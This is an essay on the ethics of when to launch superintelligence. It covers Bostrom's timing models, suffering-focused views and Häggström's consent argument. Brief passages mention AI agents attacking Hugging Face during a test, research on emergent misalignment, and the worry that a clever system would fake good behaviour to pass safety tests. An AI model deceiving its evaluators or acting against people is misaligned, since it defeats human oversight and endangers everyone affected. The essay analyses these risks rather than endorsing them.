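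One assumption behind Bostrom's argument is that distant years count about as much as near ones. He says the argument still holds with "some degree" of discounting, but a steady discount of 1 per cent a year would shrink those 10 million years to about one. Most utilitarians reject such discounting because they think a person's pain matters as much in 2500 as it does today.

The other assumption is that waiting is safe. If war, engineered diseases and other dangers had a two-in-a-thousand chance each year of ending humanity, and a successful superintelligence would remove them, then waiting fifty years would add nearly ten percentage points of risk and cancel the benefit of the safety work. Bostrom's argument supports delay only if delay is the course that makes survival most likely.

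The argument is also very demanding. If reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, then reducing it by one part in a billion is worth a delay of one year. About 60 million people die every year. A strict total utilitarian who could save them by launching now would have to let them die rather than add one part in a billion to the risk of extinction. Many people who share Bostrom's concern for future generations would refuse to go that far.

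Later in the same paper, Bostrom works out what a utilitarian with a person-affecting view should do. If nobody alive in 2003 will survive long enough to benefit from the settlement of space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of those six billion people, or 240 billion years in total. Bostrom calls this a large disaster, but one comparable in size to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it wouldn't automatically come before everything else.

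But he also thinks it overconfident to put the chance that some people now alive will last that long below 1 per cent, perhaps through medicine that reverses ageing. They might then live for billions of years with much greater mental powers. It is unclear whether such a life would contain billions of years' worth of good. Bostrom points out that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than people with much less money, though he suspects that longer life and greater powers might not lose their value as extra money does. If they don't, even a 1 per cent chance of such a life is worth an enormous amount.

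This utilitarian wants the people alive today to survive, not just humanity, and some of them die with every year of waiting. So she has to balance deaths from old age against deaths in a catastrophe, which gives her a reason for speed that the total utilitarian lacks. She still wouldn't launch if the risk were too high, since a catastrophe would kill the people she wants to save. Bostrom had already set out the basic reasoning in 2003, though some readers took his recent paper on timing, which adopts this standpoint, as a change of mind.

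### Animals and artificial minds

The calculations so far have included only humans, although the Transhumanist Declaration covers "all sentience". In *The Imperative To Abolish Suffering*, Pearce (2019) names superintelligence, superlongevity and superhappiness as transhumanism's three aims. He wants superhappiness for animals as well as people.

The present looks much worse if animals' interests count. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* cites an estimate that the meat industry killed about 70 billion land animals in 2020, or roughly nine for every person alive. Industrial technology made people richer and also made factory farming possible. A cure for ageing that left farming unchanged would let people eat meat for more years. But halting AI would not help the animals either, and advanced AI might speed up the development of meat grown without them. So it is hard to say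 whether someone who counts animals should want AI sooner or later. From this standpoint, the values of the people or machines in charge matter most.

Artificial minds could matter even more because there could be so many of them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing extreme suffering, asks readers of *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) to imagine an exact software copy of someone's brain controlling a lifelike robot. The copy would plead that it was conscious, just as the original person would, and the center sees no good reason to be sure that the copy would be wrong.

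Pearce disagrees. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), an interview thirty years after his manifesto of the same name, he argues that a mind exists only where many tiny experiences are bound into one. He thinks quantum effects in the brain bind them and that ordinary digital computers never could, however intelligent they became. He admits that this is a minority view and says an experiment on the brain could test it.

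If he is right, Bostrom's 10³⁸ simulated people would not be conscious. The case for safety over speed would still hold, because it depends on how long the future lasts rather than on how many people are in it. But a universe containing only digital machines would have no happiness or misery.

### Futures worse than extinction

Pearce wants to abolish suffering in all sentient life, mainly by rewriting genes. Even the worst moments of people and animals would be pleasant, but some moments would still feel better than others, so they could still learn and avoid injury. Gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population, could in principle extend these changes to wild animals. He expects suffering to last for at least several more centuries.

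Pearce's project rests on a more controversial theory, negative utilitarianism, which holds that preventing suffering is all that ultimately matters, with happiness at most a tiebreaker. The standard objection is that a negative utilitarian should want to destroy the world, since the dead don't suffer. Pearce disclaims any such plan and points out that the world "has no OFF switch". That is a reason to think the attempt would fail, not that it would be wrong, and he believes that non-existence would have been better than life as evolution made it. Even so, he has no reason to welcome an AI that killed only humans, because wild animals would go on suffering with nobody left to help them.

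One can give suffering special weight without going as far as Pearce. DiGiovanni describes a view philosophers call the Asymmetry, which holds that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. This fits what many people believe about having children, that a couple do nothing wrong by deciding against a child who would have been happy, but would do wrong by conceiving one whose life they knew would be nothing but agony. On this view, it is no loss if the lives in Bostrom's calculation never begin, but a vast population of miserable beings would be a catastrophe.

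The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks AI could cause suffering on an astronomical scale. A superintelligence that gathered resources from other stars would carry out an enormous amount of computation, some of which might be able to suffer. The AI might use sentient workers, or rerun the evolution of life many times as an experiment, with all the pain that involves. It could do this without being cruel, just as farmers built factory farms without hating chickens. If an AI's values go badly wrong, the center argues, the best remaining hope is that its machinery feels nothing, because even a future in which everyone is dead would be better than a galaxy full of suffering.

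Each step of this is uncertain, and DiGiovanni concedes that the worst such outcomes seem much less likely than extinction. The center replies that rare extremes may contain most of the expected suffering, just as a few enormous wars account for most deaths in war. That could be true, but like the argument from 10²⁹ lives a second, it relies on small probabilities of huge numbers, so anyone who distrusts that argument for this reason should also distrust this one.

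DiGiovanni also addresses the worry that nobody can foresee the effects of their actions over such long periods. He answers that people may only need to foresee which lasting state the world is about to enter, such as one in which a powerful AI has locked in its goals. This helps somewhat, but they would still have to judge which of those states was worse.

The suffering-focused position changes what counts as success in alignment. If people survive only because a superintelligence cares slightly about them, whether their survival is good depends on what it cares about. An AI that wanted people to exist but didn't care how they felt could be worse than one that wiped them out. DiGiovanni therefore holds that making AI do what people intend is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent astronomical suffering.

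He recommends work on particular dangers, such as conflict between AI systems and near misses in alignment. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its researchers contributed to research on "emergent misalignment", in which a language model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to act maliciously more broadly. This is early evidence that training can produce seemingly malicious behaviour, whereas Yudkowsky's argument requires only that an AI be indifferent. It doesn't show that such a system would cause suffering on a cosmic scale.

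### Acting without choosing one standpoint

Most people are unsure which of these standpoints is right. One response is to give each a probability, multiply that by how much would be at stake if it were right, and add up the results. But the largest numbers then determine the total. Someone who gave total utilitarianism a 1 per cent chance of being true would still count an expected 10²⁷ lives a second, and would act almost exactly like a total utilitarian.

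Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a different method, the moral parliament. Each moral view gets imagined delegates in proportion to how likely you think it is to be true, and the delegates bargain over what to do. A view with 1 per cent of the seats then has only a little influence, however much value it assigns to an outcome.

Suppose people now alive have 50 delegates, all possible people have 30, and those who might suffer most have 20. The 30 care a great deal about risk but hardly mind a decade's delay. They could offer the 50 heavy spending on treatments for ageing that don't need superintelligence, in return for more time for safety work. The 20 might support this if everyone agreed not to build systems that were likely to suffer, which would require little sacrifice from the others. Each group would then get what it cares about most, though not its first choice, on terms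 the others could accept.

The outcome depends heavily on the voting rules. Under simple majority voting, delegates for a view with 51 seats could ignore the rest, so the parliament needs a procedure that gives small groups bargaining power. The method also starts from your own estimate of how likely each view is to be right. It can help one undecided person, but people with different estimates will end up with different bargains.

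A simpler approach is to look for actions that people with nearly any moral view would approve of. DiGiovanni suggests that preventing extreme suffering may be one, since people agree that such suffering is bad even when they disagree about what is good. Others reply that preventing extinction should come first, because the survivors could go on thinking about ethics and correct their mistakes. DiGiovanni answers that in the worst futures, people with humane values would probably have lost control, so nobody could correct those futures either. That seems right, and it is a reason to be wary of anything irreversible, though death from old age is also irreversible for the person who dies.

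Bostrom appealed to the moral parliament when critics attacked his recent paper on timing. They complained that it ignored much of what people now alive want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. He replied that wanting one's parents to live favours faster development, and that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as the whole truth. He said it might be one caucus in a moral parliament and was worth studying separately for that reason. This is a sensible way to do philosophy, but it means that the paper's preference for speed is one group's starting position in a negotiation. Bostrom had planned to analyse the impersonal view as well, but left it out because the paper was already too long.

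## Weighing longer lives against the risk of extinction

Someone who counts only people now alive has a reason to hurry and a reason to be careful, and needs a way to compare them. Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026, version 1.0) uses a series of models to turn these two reasons into a launch date. Anyone can redo its main results with a calculator, which is worth doing because its most striking figure means less than it seems to. Only some of the assumptions have much effect on the best launch date, but changing those moves it by decades.

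### The surgery analogy

Bostrom compares humanity's choice about building superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The patient is unlikely to die on any given day, but without the operation he can expect to live only several more months. He may die during surgery, but if he survives he gains many healthy years. Whether and when he should have the operation depends on how risky it is, how fast surgeons are improving and how long he can wait. Opponents of superintelligence sometimes compare building it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom argues that humanity, unlike someone who refuses to play, isn't safe if it abstains, since about 170,000 people die every day.

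The surgery analogy works better for individuals than for humanity as a whole. A patient who dies in surgery leaves his children behind, while a superintelligence that killed everyone would also kill the children and prevent any descendants. The patient also decides only for himself. Bostrom deliberately leaves out descendants because he is asking what follows from the person-affecting view.

His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence today with never launching one. Suppose people now alive have 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). Suppose also that a successful launch would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If launching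 has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the threshold would be 33 per cent. Making life better as well as longer raises both thresholds, to 98.6 and 66.7 per cent if years after the launch are worth twice as much as years now.

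The 97 per cent figure is the risk at which life expectancy breaks even. At that risk, a person would have a 97 per cent chance of dying today and a 3 per cent chance of living for 1,400 more years, which averages out at the 40 or so years she had already. Hardly anyone would think these two prospects equally good. Bostrom has said that calling such a risk "acceptable" on the strength of this model would be highly misleading. He is less careful in his abstract, where he writes that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". He also seems to have been unsure how strongly to put the main claim. In the text on his website, he writes that it "becomes clear" that people will live longer on average if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the forum text of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he writes only that it "becomes plausible".

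The risk in the model is the risk of extinction, which may be lower than the risk that alignment fails, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. But the worst outcome in the model is zero further years of life, which leaves out futures worse than death. Anyone who fears those futures should tolerate less risk than the formulas suggest.

### When waiting stops paying

In reality people can also launch later, after more work on safety. Bostrom assumes that until the launch people die at a constant rate m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year, and that after a successful launch the rate falls to m₁ = 1/1,400. If researchers remove a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, then a starting risk of p₀ falls over t years to

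p(t) = p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g)

For example, if g is 10 per cent, r is about 0.105. A person's expected remaining years, if the launch happens at time t, are then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The part before the plus sign is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The rest is her chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that would follow.

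Calculus gives the best t, but it is easier to ask what someone who is still alive gains and loses by waiting a little longer. She gains the time itself, at a rate of one year per year. Safety work also lowers the risk p at a rate of rp, and removing risk is worth 1/m₁ years of life for each unit removed. But she may die before the launch, at a rate of m₀, and then she loses the (1 − p)/m₁ years that a launch now would have been worth to her. Waiting stops paying when the gains equal the loss:

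1 + rp/m₁ = m₀(1 − p)/m₁

Multiplying through by m₁ and solving for p gives the level of risk at which to launch:

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

The starting risk does not appear in this formula and affects only the length of the wait, which is ln(p₀/p*)/r. With g at 10 per cent, p* is 0.0243/0.1304, or about 18.6 per cent. The risk takes about 9.4 years to fall to that level from 50 per cent, and about 8 months from 20 per cent. At 18.6 per cent, waiting another year would add about 27.5 years of expected life from improved safety and one year from the wait itself, but would subtract about 28.5 years because of the chance of dying first.

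Running the model again each year gives the same launch date, because the risk falls while people wait and the level of risk at which they should launch doesn't change. One reader worried that each new run would put the launch another few years away, so people would never launch. That would happen if the risk didn't fall.

The rate of safety progress matters a great deal, so the table applies Bostrom's formula to several rates. The 5 per cent row and the launch levels are new calculations. Most of the other waits also appear in his paper.

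| Risk removed each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(For a starting risk of 95 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has 14.3 years, which seems to be a slip, since the paper's own formula gives 31.)

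Waits are short when progress is fast, because researchers soon finish most of the work. They are also short, or zero, when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves so little. The longest waits come in between, and only when the starting risk is high. In the top row, where researchers can remove only 1 per cent of the danger each year, the best choice in the model is to launch at a 69 per cent risk of extinction. This has the uncomfortable implication that the less anyone can do about the danger, the more of it people should accept. That does follow if the only alternative is for everyone alive to die of old age. But the answer depends mainly on r, which nobody has measured, so the numbers in the left-hand column are assumptions.

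Raising the 1,400-year figure barely changes the model's results. If success made people practically immortal, the launch level at 10 per cent progress would rise only from 18.6 to 19.2 per cent. Some readers had thought the figure arbitrary and suspected that a million years would have made immediate launch look right almost everywhere. But once the gain is very large, the results depend mostly on the chance of achieving it. A ten-year delay between the launch and the cure also makes little difference, because a later launch would still push the cure back just as far. A much smaller gain does change the results. If success brings 60 years instead of 1,400, the launch level is 6.4 per cent and the wait from a 50 per cent risk is about 19.5 years.

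### Discounting, better lives and caution

One complication Bostrom adds is that people may care less about future years simply because they are far away. With a discount rate ρ, the launch level becomes (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r). At a rate of 3 per cent a year and a starting risk of 50 per cent, the wait grows from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

Discounting has a much larger effect on the choice between launching now and never. At 3 per cent, 1,400 expected years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted ones, while the 40 years that people already have are worth about 18. The break-even risk is then 1 − 18.2/32.6, or about 44 per cent instead of 97. This is consistent with Bostrom's own table, in which, at this discount rate and with no safety progress, people should launch at a 20 per cent risk and never launch at 50 per cent. But it is in tension with his remark in the introduction that the conclusion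 holds even under very pessimistic assumptions about AI. A pessimist who discounts the future at an ordinary rate, and thinks life after the launch would be longer but no better, shouldn't launch at all unless safety improves.

If life after the launch would be twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. But with 3 per cent discounting and 10 per cent safety progress, people should launch immediately only if the risk is below about 34 per cent, however good life would become. Above that, a year of waiting raises their chance of reaching that future by more than it lowers the future's discounted value. If life would improve, a higher discount rate can also shorten the wait instead of lengthening it, because impatient people want the good years to start soon. At 10 per cent safety progress and a 50 per cent starting risk, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent lengthens the wait from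 10.4 to 12.5 years if life gets no better, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life becomes twice as good.

People may also be reluctant to gamble with the years they have. Few would flip a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once. Bostrom models this caution with a standard formula in which the value of x years of life, adjusted for quality and discounted, is proportional to x^(1−γ). He sets γ at 0.26, in line with studies of how people value length of life, which raises the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

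| Assumptions, each added to the ones above | Wait from a 50% risk | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Only length of life counts | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
| Life after launch twice as good | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
| Moderate caution (γ = 0.26) | 8.4 years | 20.6% |

That value of γ implies only mild caution. Someone with it would take the coin flip if heads multiplied her remaining life by a little more than two and a half, and many people would still refuse. But it takes a lot of caution to overturn the basic result. Someone who would refuse unless heads multiplied her remaining life by 32 has a γ of 0.8. Without discounting, she would still gain from launching now instead of never at any risk up to about 51 per cent, because in the model her remaining life would be 35 times as long if she survived the launch.

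### Hurrying to AGI and then pausing

The calculations so far assume that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it more likely that safety research would speed up once an AGI existed, because researchers could examine the actual system, observe it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Progress would slow again after they solved the easiest problems. He therefore treats the time until AGI is available separately from any pause before its release. In his scenarios, researchers remove 5 or 10 per cent of the risk each year before AGI. After it arrives, they remove risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for 0.3 years, then 25 per cent for a year, then 5 or 10 per cent for five years, and 2 per cent from then on.

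Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk today is 50 per cent and researchers remove 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year. The risk is about 30 per cent when AGI arrives. If developers then pause before launching it, less than four months of rapid work reduces the risk to 21 per cent, and another year reduces it to 15 per cent. The best plan is to launch then, after a total pause of 1.3 years. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best pause is 3.6 months.

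The model becomes more controversial when people can also choose how quickly AGI arrives. Since a year of work after AGI removes more risk than a year before it, they may do best to reach AGI sooner and use some of the time saved for the pause. With a starting risk of 20 per cent in the same scenario, they should skip the five years if they can, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would have. Bostrom's slogan for this approach is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should reach AGI quickly and then pause before launching it.

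The value of this advice depends on how likely developers are to pause. In one case, AGI is five years away, the risk is 50 per cent and researchers remove 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year. Bostrom's best plan is to build AGI now and pause for 1.3 years, which leaves a risk of 26 per cent at launch. If developers hurry and competition then prevents the pause, they launch with the risk still at 50 per cent. Five years of ordinary development with no pause would have reduced it to 39 per cent. So anyone who doubts that companies would pause should be wary of hurrying. Bostrom says that the leading developer is at most a few months ahead, which is less than most of the pauses he recommends, and he lists many ways in which a pause could backfire.

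The model also assumes that an AGI can cause a catastrophe only when people launch it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, before anyone had decided they were safe to release. If studying a powerful system is dangerous, some of the risk begins when AGI is built, and a pause before launch can't remove it. Bostrom considers a world that becomes more dangerous as AGI approaches, for instance because weaker AI helps people make biological weapons. When he doubles the death rate during the pause, the best pauses become shorter or stay the same. But the higher death rate represents dangers from outside the laboratory, which a launch would end, while a danger from the system itself would be a reason to delay building it.

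Testing would let people adapt their plan to what they learn. In Bostrom's version, the system's initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 per cent, and researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a risk of 30 per cent has a 30 per cent chance of failing each test. Such tests can distinguish a terrible system from a decent one but are poor at finer distinctions. If a system is equally likely to have a risk of 5 or 50 per cent, then after three passes the lower figure is about seven times as likely as the higher. If the two possible risks are 10 and 20 per cent, the lower figure is only about 1.4 times as likely after three passes.

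In the scenario with AGI five years away and 10 per cent progress, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another scenario, where AGI is already available, they shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly increase the risk, because people launch early when a system keeps passing. These results assume that dangerous systems fail the tests more often than safe ones. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a clever enough system would fake good behaviour, passing would be no evidence of safety.

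### People who can't wait

The figure of 40 years is an average, and the best launch date varies from person to person. In this model, someone with five years left faces a death rate of about 20 per cent a year. If safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10 per cent a year, she should want a launch as soon as the risk is below 65 per cent. Someone with 60 years left should wait until it is about 13 per cent. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, the older person would launch today and the younger one in about 13 years. (These are new calculations using Bostrom's first timing formula, which ignores the rise in death rates with age.) People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose than people who are comfortable.

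Many moral philosophers and economists think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off would make the best launch date earlier, since the old, the sick and the poor gain most from an early launch. Poor countries have younger populations, but he says their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

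One could reply that the old are well off in one respect, because they have already had a long life. Bostrom answers with a case in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30, but a single dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to say that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just because he has lived for less time. On another view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. The old would then gain little from a launch and the young could lose decades, so people should wait significantly longer.

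Bostrom rejects the view that people eventually have had enough of life. He thinks extra years seem unappealing at ninety because of illness and loneliness, which a successful launch of superintelligence is supposed to end. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but it doesn't show that they would accept a large risk to everyone else's lives to get more.

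The argument from priority also assumes that the worse off would receive the treatment. Bostrom sets aside most questions about who would benefit. If only one person in ten got the 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, average life expectancy would still rise at any risk up to about 77 per cent, although nine people in ten would be taking that risk without any benefit.

### If other medicine comes first

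Waiting harms people now alive because some die in the meantime, so anything else that kept them alive would reduce that harm. Medical progress is a strong argument for launching later, but only a weak one for never launching. The figures here come from putting new numbers into Bostrom's formula and are not his own. If ordinary medicine halved the death rate, m₀, to 1/80, the launch level at 10 per cent safety progress would fall from 18.6 to 10 per cent. The wait would grow from 9.4 to about 15 years if the risk started at 50 per cent, and from 8 months to more than six and a half years if it started at 20 per cent. The break-even risk for launching now instead of never would fall only from 97 to 94 per cent.

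The futurist David Wood argues for funding rejuvenation research to reduce the risk from AI, and the formula shows how this could work. People who expect to die within a few years have good reason to gamble on superintelligence, but a treatment that gave them decades would let them wait for better odds. It would also weaken More's argument about people who are dying now. People can support the research without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, because even those who expect no danger from it would like to live longer.

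Halving the death rate would be very hard, however, since it means raising the world's average remaining life from 40 years to 80. A gain of only five years would lower the launch level to about 17 per cent and add roughly a year to the wait. The treatments would also have to reach most of the world, including people who can't pay much for them.

Bostrom accepts that a medical breakthrough would change the best date to launch AGI. If people had good reason to be confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to launch in 50 years' time. Their risk of dying during those 50 years of safety work would be no greater than the risk they now face in less than ten. In one of his tables, the death rate drops to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI becomes available. In the scenario with a 50 per cent starting risk and 10 per cent safety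 progress, the best pause then grows from 1.3 to 6.1 years. It grows no further because safety progress slows after the early gains and people in that model still discount the future.

Critics complained that Bostrom tries many values for the speed of safety work but never estimates how likely a breakthrough in longevity medicine is. The criticism is fair, because a 40-year-old deciding how much risk to accept from AI needs to know her chances of reaching 120 without it. In his replies, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the AI timeline that is best for existing people. He called progress so far slow, but thought that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

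Bostrom said much the same about cryonics, the storage of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If everyone used it and it worked half the time, it would have roughly the effect of halving the death rate, because half the deaths during the wait would be temporary. He thinks there is at least a decent chance that today's methods preserve enough of the brain, but hardly anyone signs up.

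### If later generations count for something

It is easy to see how much future people could matter to these results. Suppose that extinction would also cost L years of life among future generations for every person now alive. Launching now is then better than never launching when

(1 − x) × 1,400 − xL > 40

which holds when x is below 1,360/(1,400 + L). At L = 0 this gives Bostrom's 97 per cent, at L = 1,000 it gives 57, at L = 10,000 about 12 and at L = 100,000 about 1.3. These figures are not in his paper. They assume that humanity would otherwise survive for long enough to have those generations, whether it launches or not.

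If the population stayed at its present size, each year that humanity survived would add as many years of life as there are people alive today. An L of 10,000 therefore represents 10,000 more years of humanity counted at full value, or 100,000 years counted at a tenth. Someone who cares only slightly about future generations could easily reach that figure. With L at 10,000, a starting risk of 50 per cent and 10 per cent safety progress, the best wait before launch is about 35 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch is a little over 1 per cent.

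One reader asked how much safer people could be if they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the same example, the best launch date on selfish grounds gives people about 910 expected years and an 18.6 per cent risk of extinction. Waiting another ten years or so leaves them with about 819 expected years and cuts the risk to 6.3 per cent. That seems a good trade, since it removes two-thirds of the risk, but a further 18 per cent of people now alive would die before the launch.

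In a 2021 model that Bostrom describes, Binder weighed the one-off danger of launching superintelligence against the danger that something else destroys humanity first. In the model, humanity should launch when the proportional rate at which safety improves equals the yearly risk from other causes, h. If "safety" means the chance of a successful launch, humanity should launch once the launch risk has fallen to h/(h + r), where r is the proportional rate at which that risk falls each year. Bostrom's formula is almost the same. The main difference is that it uses the yearly chance that a person dies, while Binder's uses the yearly chance that humanity does.

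This explains much of the difference between the two moral views. Individual people die at about 2.5 per cent a year. If humanity's yearly risk of extinction from other causes is 0.2 per cent, as in the earlier example, then h/(h + r) with safety progress of 10 per cent a year is about 1.9 per cent, a tenth of Bostrom's 18.6 per cent. The wait from a 50 per cent risk would then be about 31 years.

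In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks a different question. As Bostrom summarises the model, a planner who wants to maximise total well-being decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth declines. If it declines quickly, people soon have more to lose than to gain, and the planner should switch the AI off early. But if the AI also lowers death rates, the planner should accept far more total risk. So in Jones's model, as in Bostrom's, longer life is a much better reason for taking risks than greater wealth. Someone who expects AI to make people rich without curing ageing should be much more cautious than either set of headline figures suggests.

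The sharpest dispute over Bostrom's paper began with footnote 21. The paper's models treat the risk as the chance that everyone dies, but the footnote says it could also be read as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A reader pointed out that, under the simplest model, a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is therefore equivalent to a plan that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and leave the other 3 per cent to live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that plan abhorrent. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should prefer it to the gamble, because the survivors could have descendants. The reader concluded that the gamble must be at least as bad as the plan.

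Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that he built the later ones because it leaves out so much, including how benefits are distributed. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results are equally good. A lottery would also give everyone the same chance but leave some people dead and others with enormously long lives, and some egalitarians object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. The reader answered that the problem remains in the later models, though with smaller numbers. For example, with 5 per cent safety progress and a starting risk of 50 per cent, people would still launch at a risk of 32 per cent under the timing model.

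Bostrom is right that the comparison doesn't prove the gamble wrong. The reader's plan is horrible largely because some people deliberately kill others for their own benefit, while in the gamble everyone faces the same danger and hopes for the same reward. But launching a system with a one-in-three chance of killing everyone is not much like standing aside while technology progresses, because particular people would have to decide to launch it. The reader is also right that later generations make the gamble worse than its number of expected deaths suggests, and adjusting the discount rate or people's caution about their own lives won't add that to the model.

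## Asking the people who would bear the risk

Bostrom's heart patient has the right to refuse the operation, a right the rest of humanity may not get with superintelligence. Operating without asking would badly wrong him, even if the surgeon expected it to add ten years to his life. So even if the expected benefits of launching a superintelligence outweigh the risks, it doesn't follow that its builders may launch it on everyone else's behalf.

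### Häggström's argument

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi. A drawbridge has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger says no, but at least the driver asked. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, was then about to release GPT-5, and he had asked few or none of the eight billion people whom Häggström thought he might be endangering. Nobody knows the risk from a new model, and its benefits could be far greater than five minutes saved. But so many more lives are at stake that Häggström thinks Altman should show even more restraint than the driver. (GPT-5 came out that month without a catastrophe, though a gamble that comes off may still have been wrong to take.)

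A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström takes that figure seriously but doesn't base his case on it, because philosophers still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He turns instead to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest risk of extinction a person would accept in return for what AI might bring. Aaronson put his own at 2 per cent. Häggström won't name his, but thinks the present risk is well into double digits and far above his own limit.

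If one company may take a 2 per cent risk with one model, its competitors can presumably do the same with each of theirs. After 35 such releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. People would therefore have to agree to the total risk, not just the risk from each model. People also have different Faust parameters, and Aaronson's 2 per cent gives him no obvious right to impose that risk on a neighbour whose parameter is zero.

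Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that people endanger each other all the time without asking permission, for example by driving to work or passing on the flu, so the fact that AGI might kill people doesn't settle the argument. Häggström would agree, since he wouldn't mind a traffic manoeuvre with a one in 10³⁰ chance of killing him. But driving is acceptable partly because the risk is small, nearly everyone both imposes it and benefits from it, and elected governments set the rules. A company that launched a system with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone could claim, at most, that everyone might benefit.

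In medicine, informed consent means each patient understands the risks and can refuse. Häggström doubts that this works for projects that affect everyone. If each person had a veto, one refusal among eight billion would stop the project, so the rule would amount to prohibition. It would also have blocked much of the technology that has made people richer. If a majority could bind the rest, some people would face the risk without agreeing to it, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks nobody should call this informed consent. Häggström asks instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent", which would require elections centred on the risks of AI and voters who understood them. He thinks AI companies need this consent even if their projects kill nobody, because success would transform work and the rest of society.

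Häggström sets a more specific test in *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom's timing paper. He accepts that asking literally everyone would be "a bit much" but wants consent from "a solid majority of the world's population". The two tests could give different answers. Americans could elect a government that favoured building superintelligence, after a campaign mainly about that issue, but they would still be only about 4 per cent of the people at risk.

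Häggström also accuses Bostrom of ignoring what people want. He is an existing person who cares about future generations, but the timing model gives that concern no weight. He imagines asking an ordinary person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He expects her to swear in disbelief rather than give a percentage. Häggström says it would be paternalistic to reply that people are confused and would agree with Bostrom's calculations if they thought clearly. He also says that Bostrom's silence about consent suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset".

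The omission is a real gap in the paper, but Häggström is guessing how an ordinary person would answer. People often react badly to a strange question and think differently later, and someone with a terminal illness might not swear.

### Bostrom's replies

Other readers had complained that Bostrom's surgery analogy left out the patient's preferences. He answered that the patient "presumably gets to make the final decision", and that someone can study the trade-offs to inform that choice without claiming the right to make it. This is a good defence of studying the trade-offs, since telling a patient the odds doesn't force him to have the operation, but it also concedes much of what Häggström wants.

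But Bostrom added that the outcome will probably come from processes that are not "morally optimal or maximally legitimate", so he is mainly interested in how people with some influence might nudge the outcome. That is realistic, but the head of an AI company could use the same reasoning to excuse not asking anyone. Häggström has such readers in mind and names Amodei. Bostrom conceded that people would plausibly quote his paper without its qualifications.

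He also argued that ordinary politics takes an even narrower view than his paper does, because voters and governments care little about people who might live thousands of years from now and not much about living people abroad. One critic replied that governments plan for centuries of nuclear waste storage, and thought almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived out their lives happily. Another reader cited a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way.

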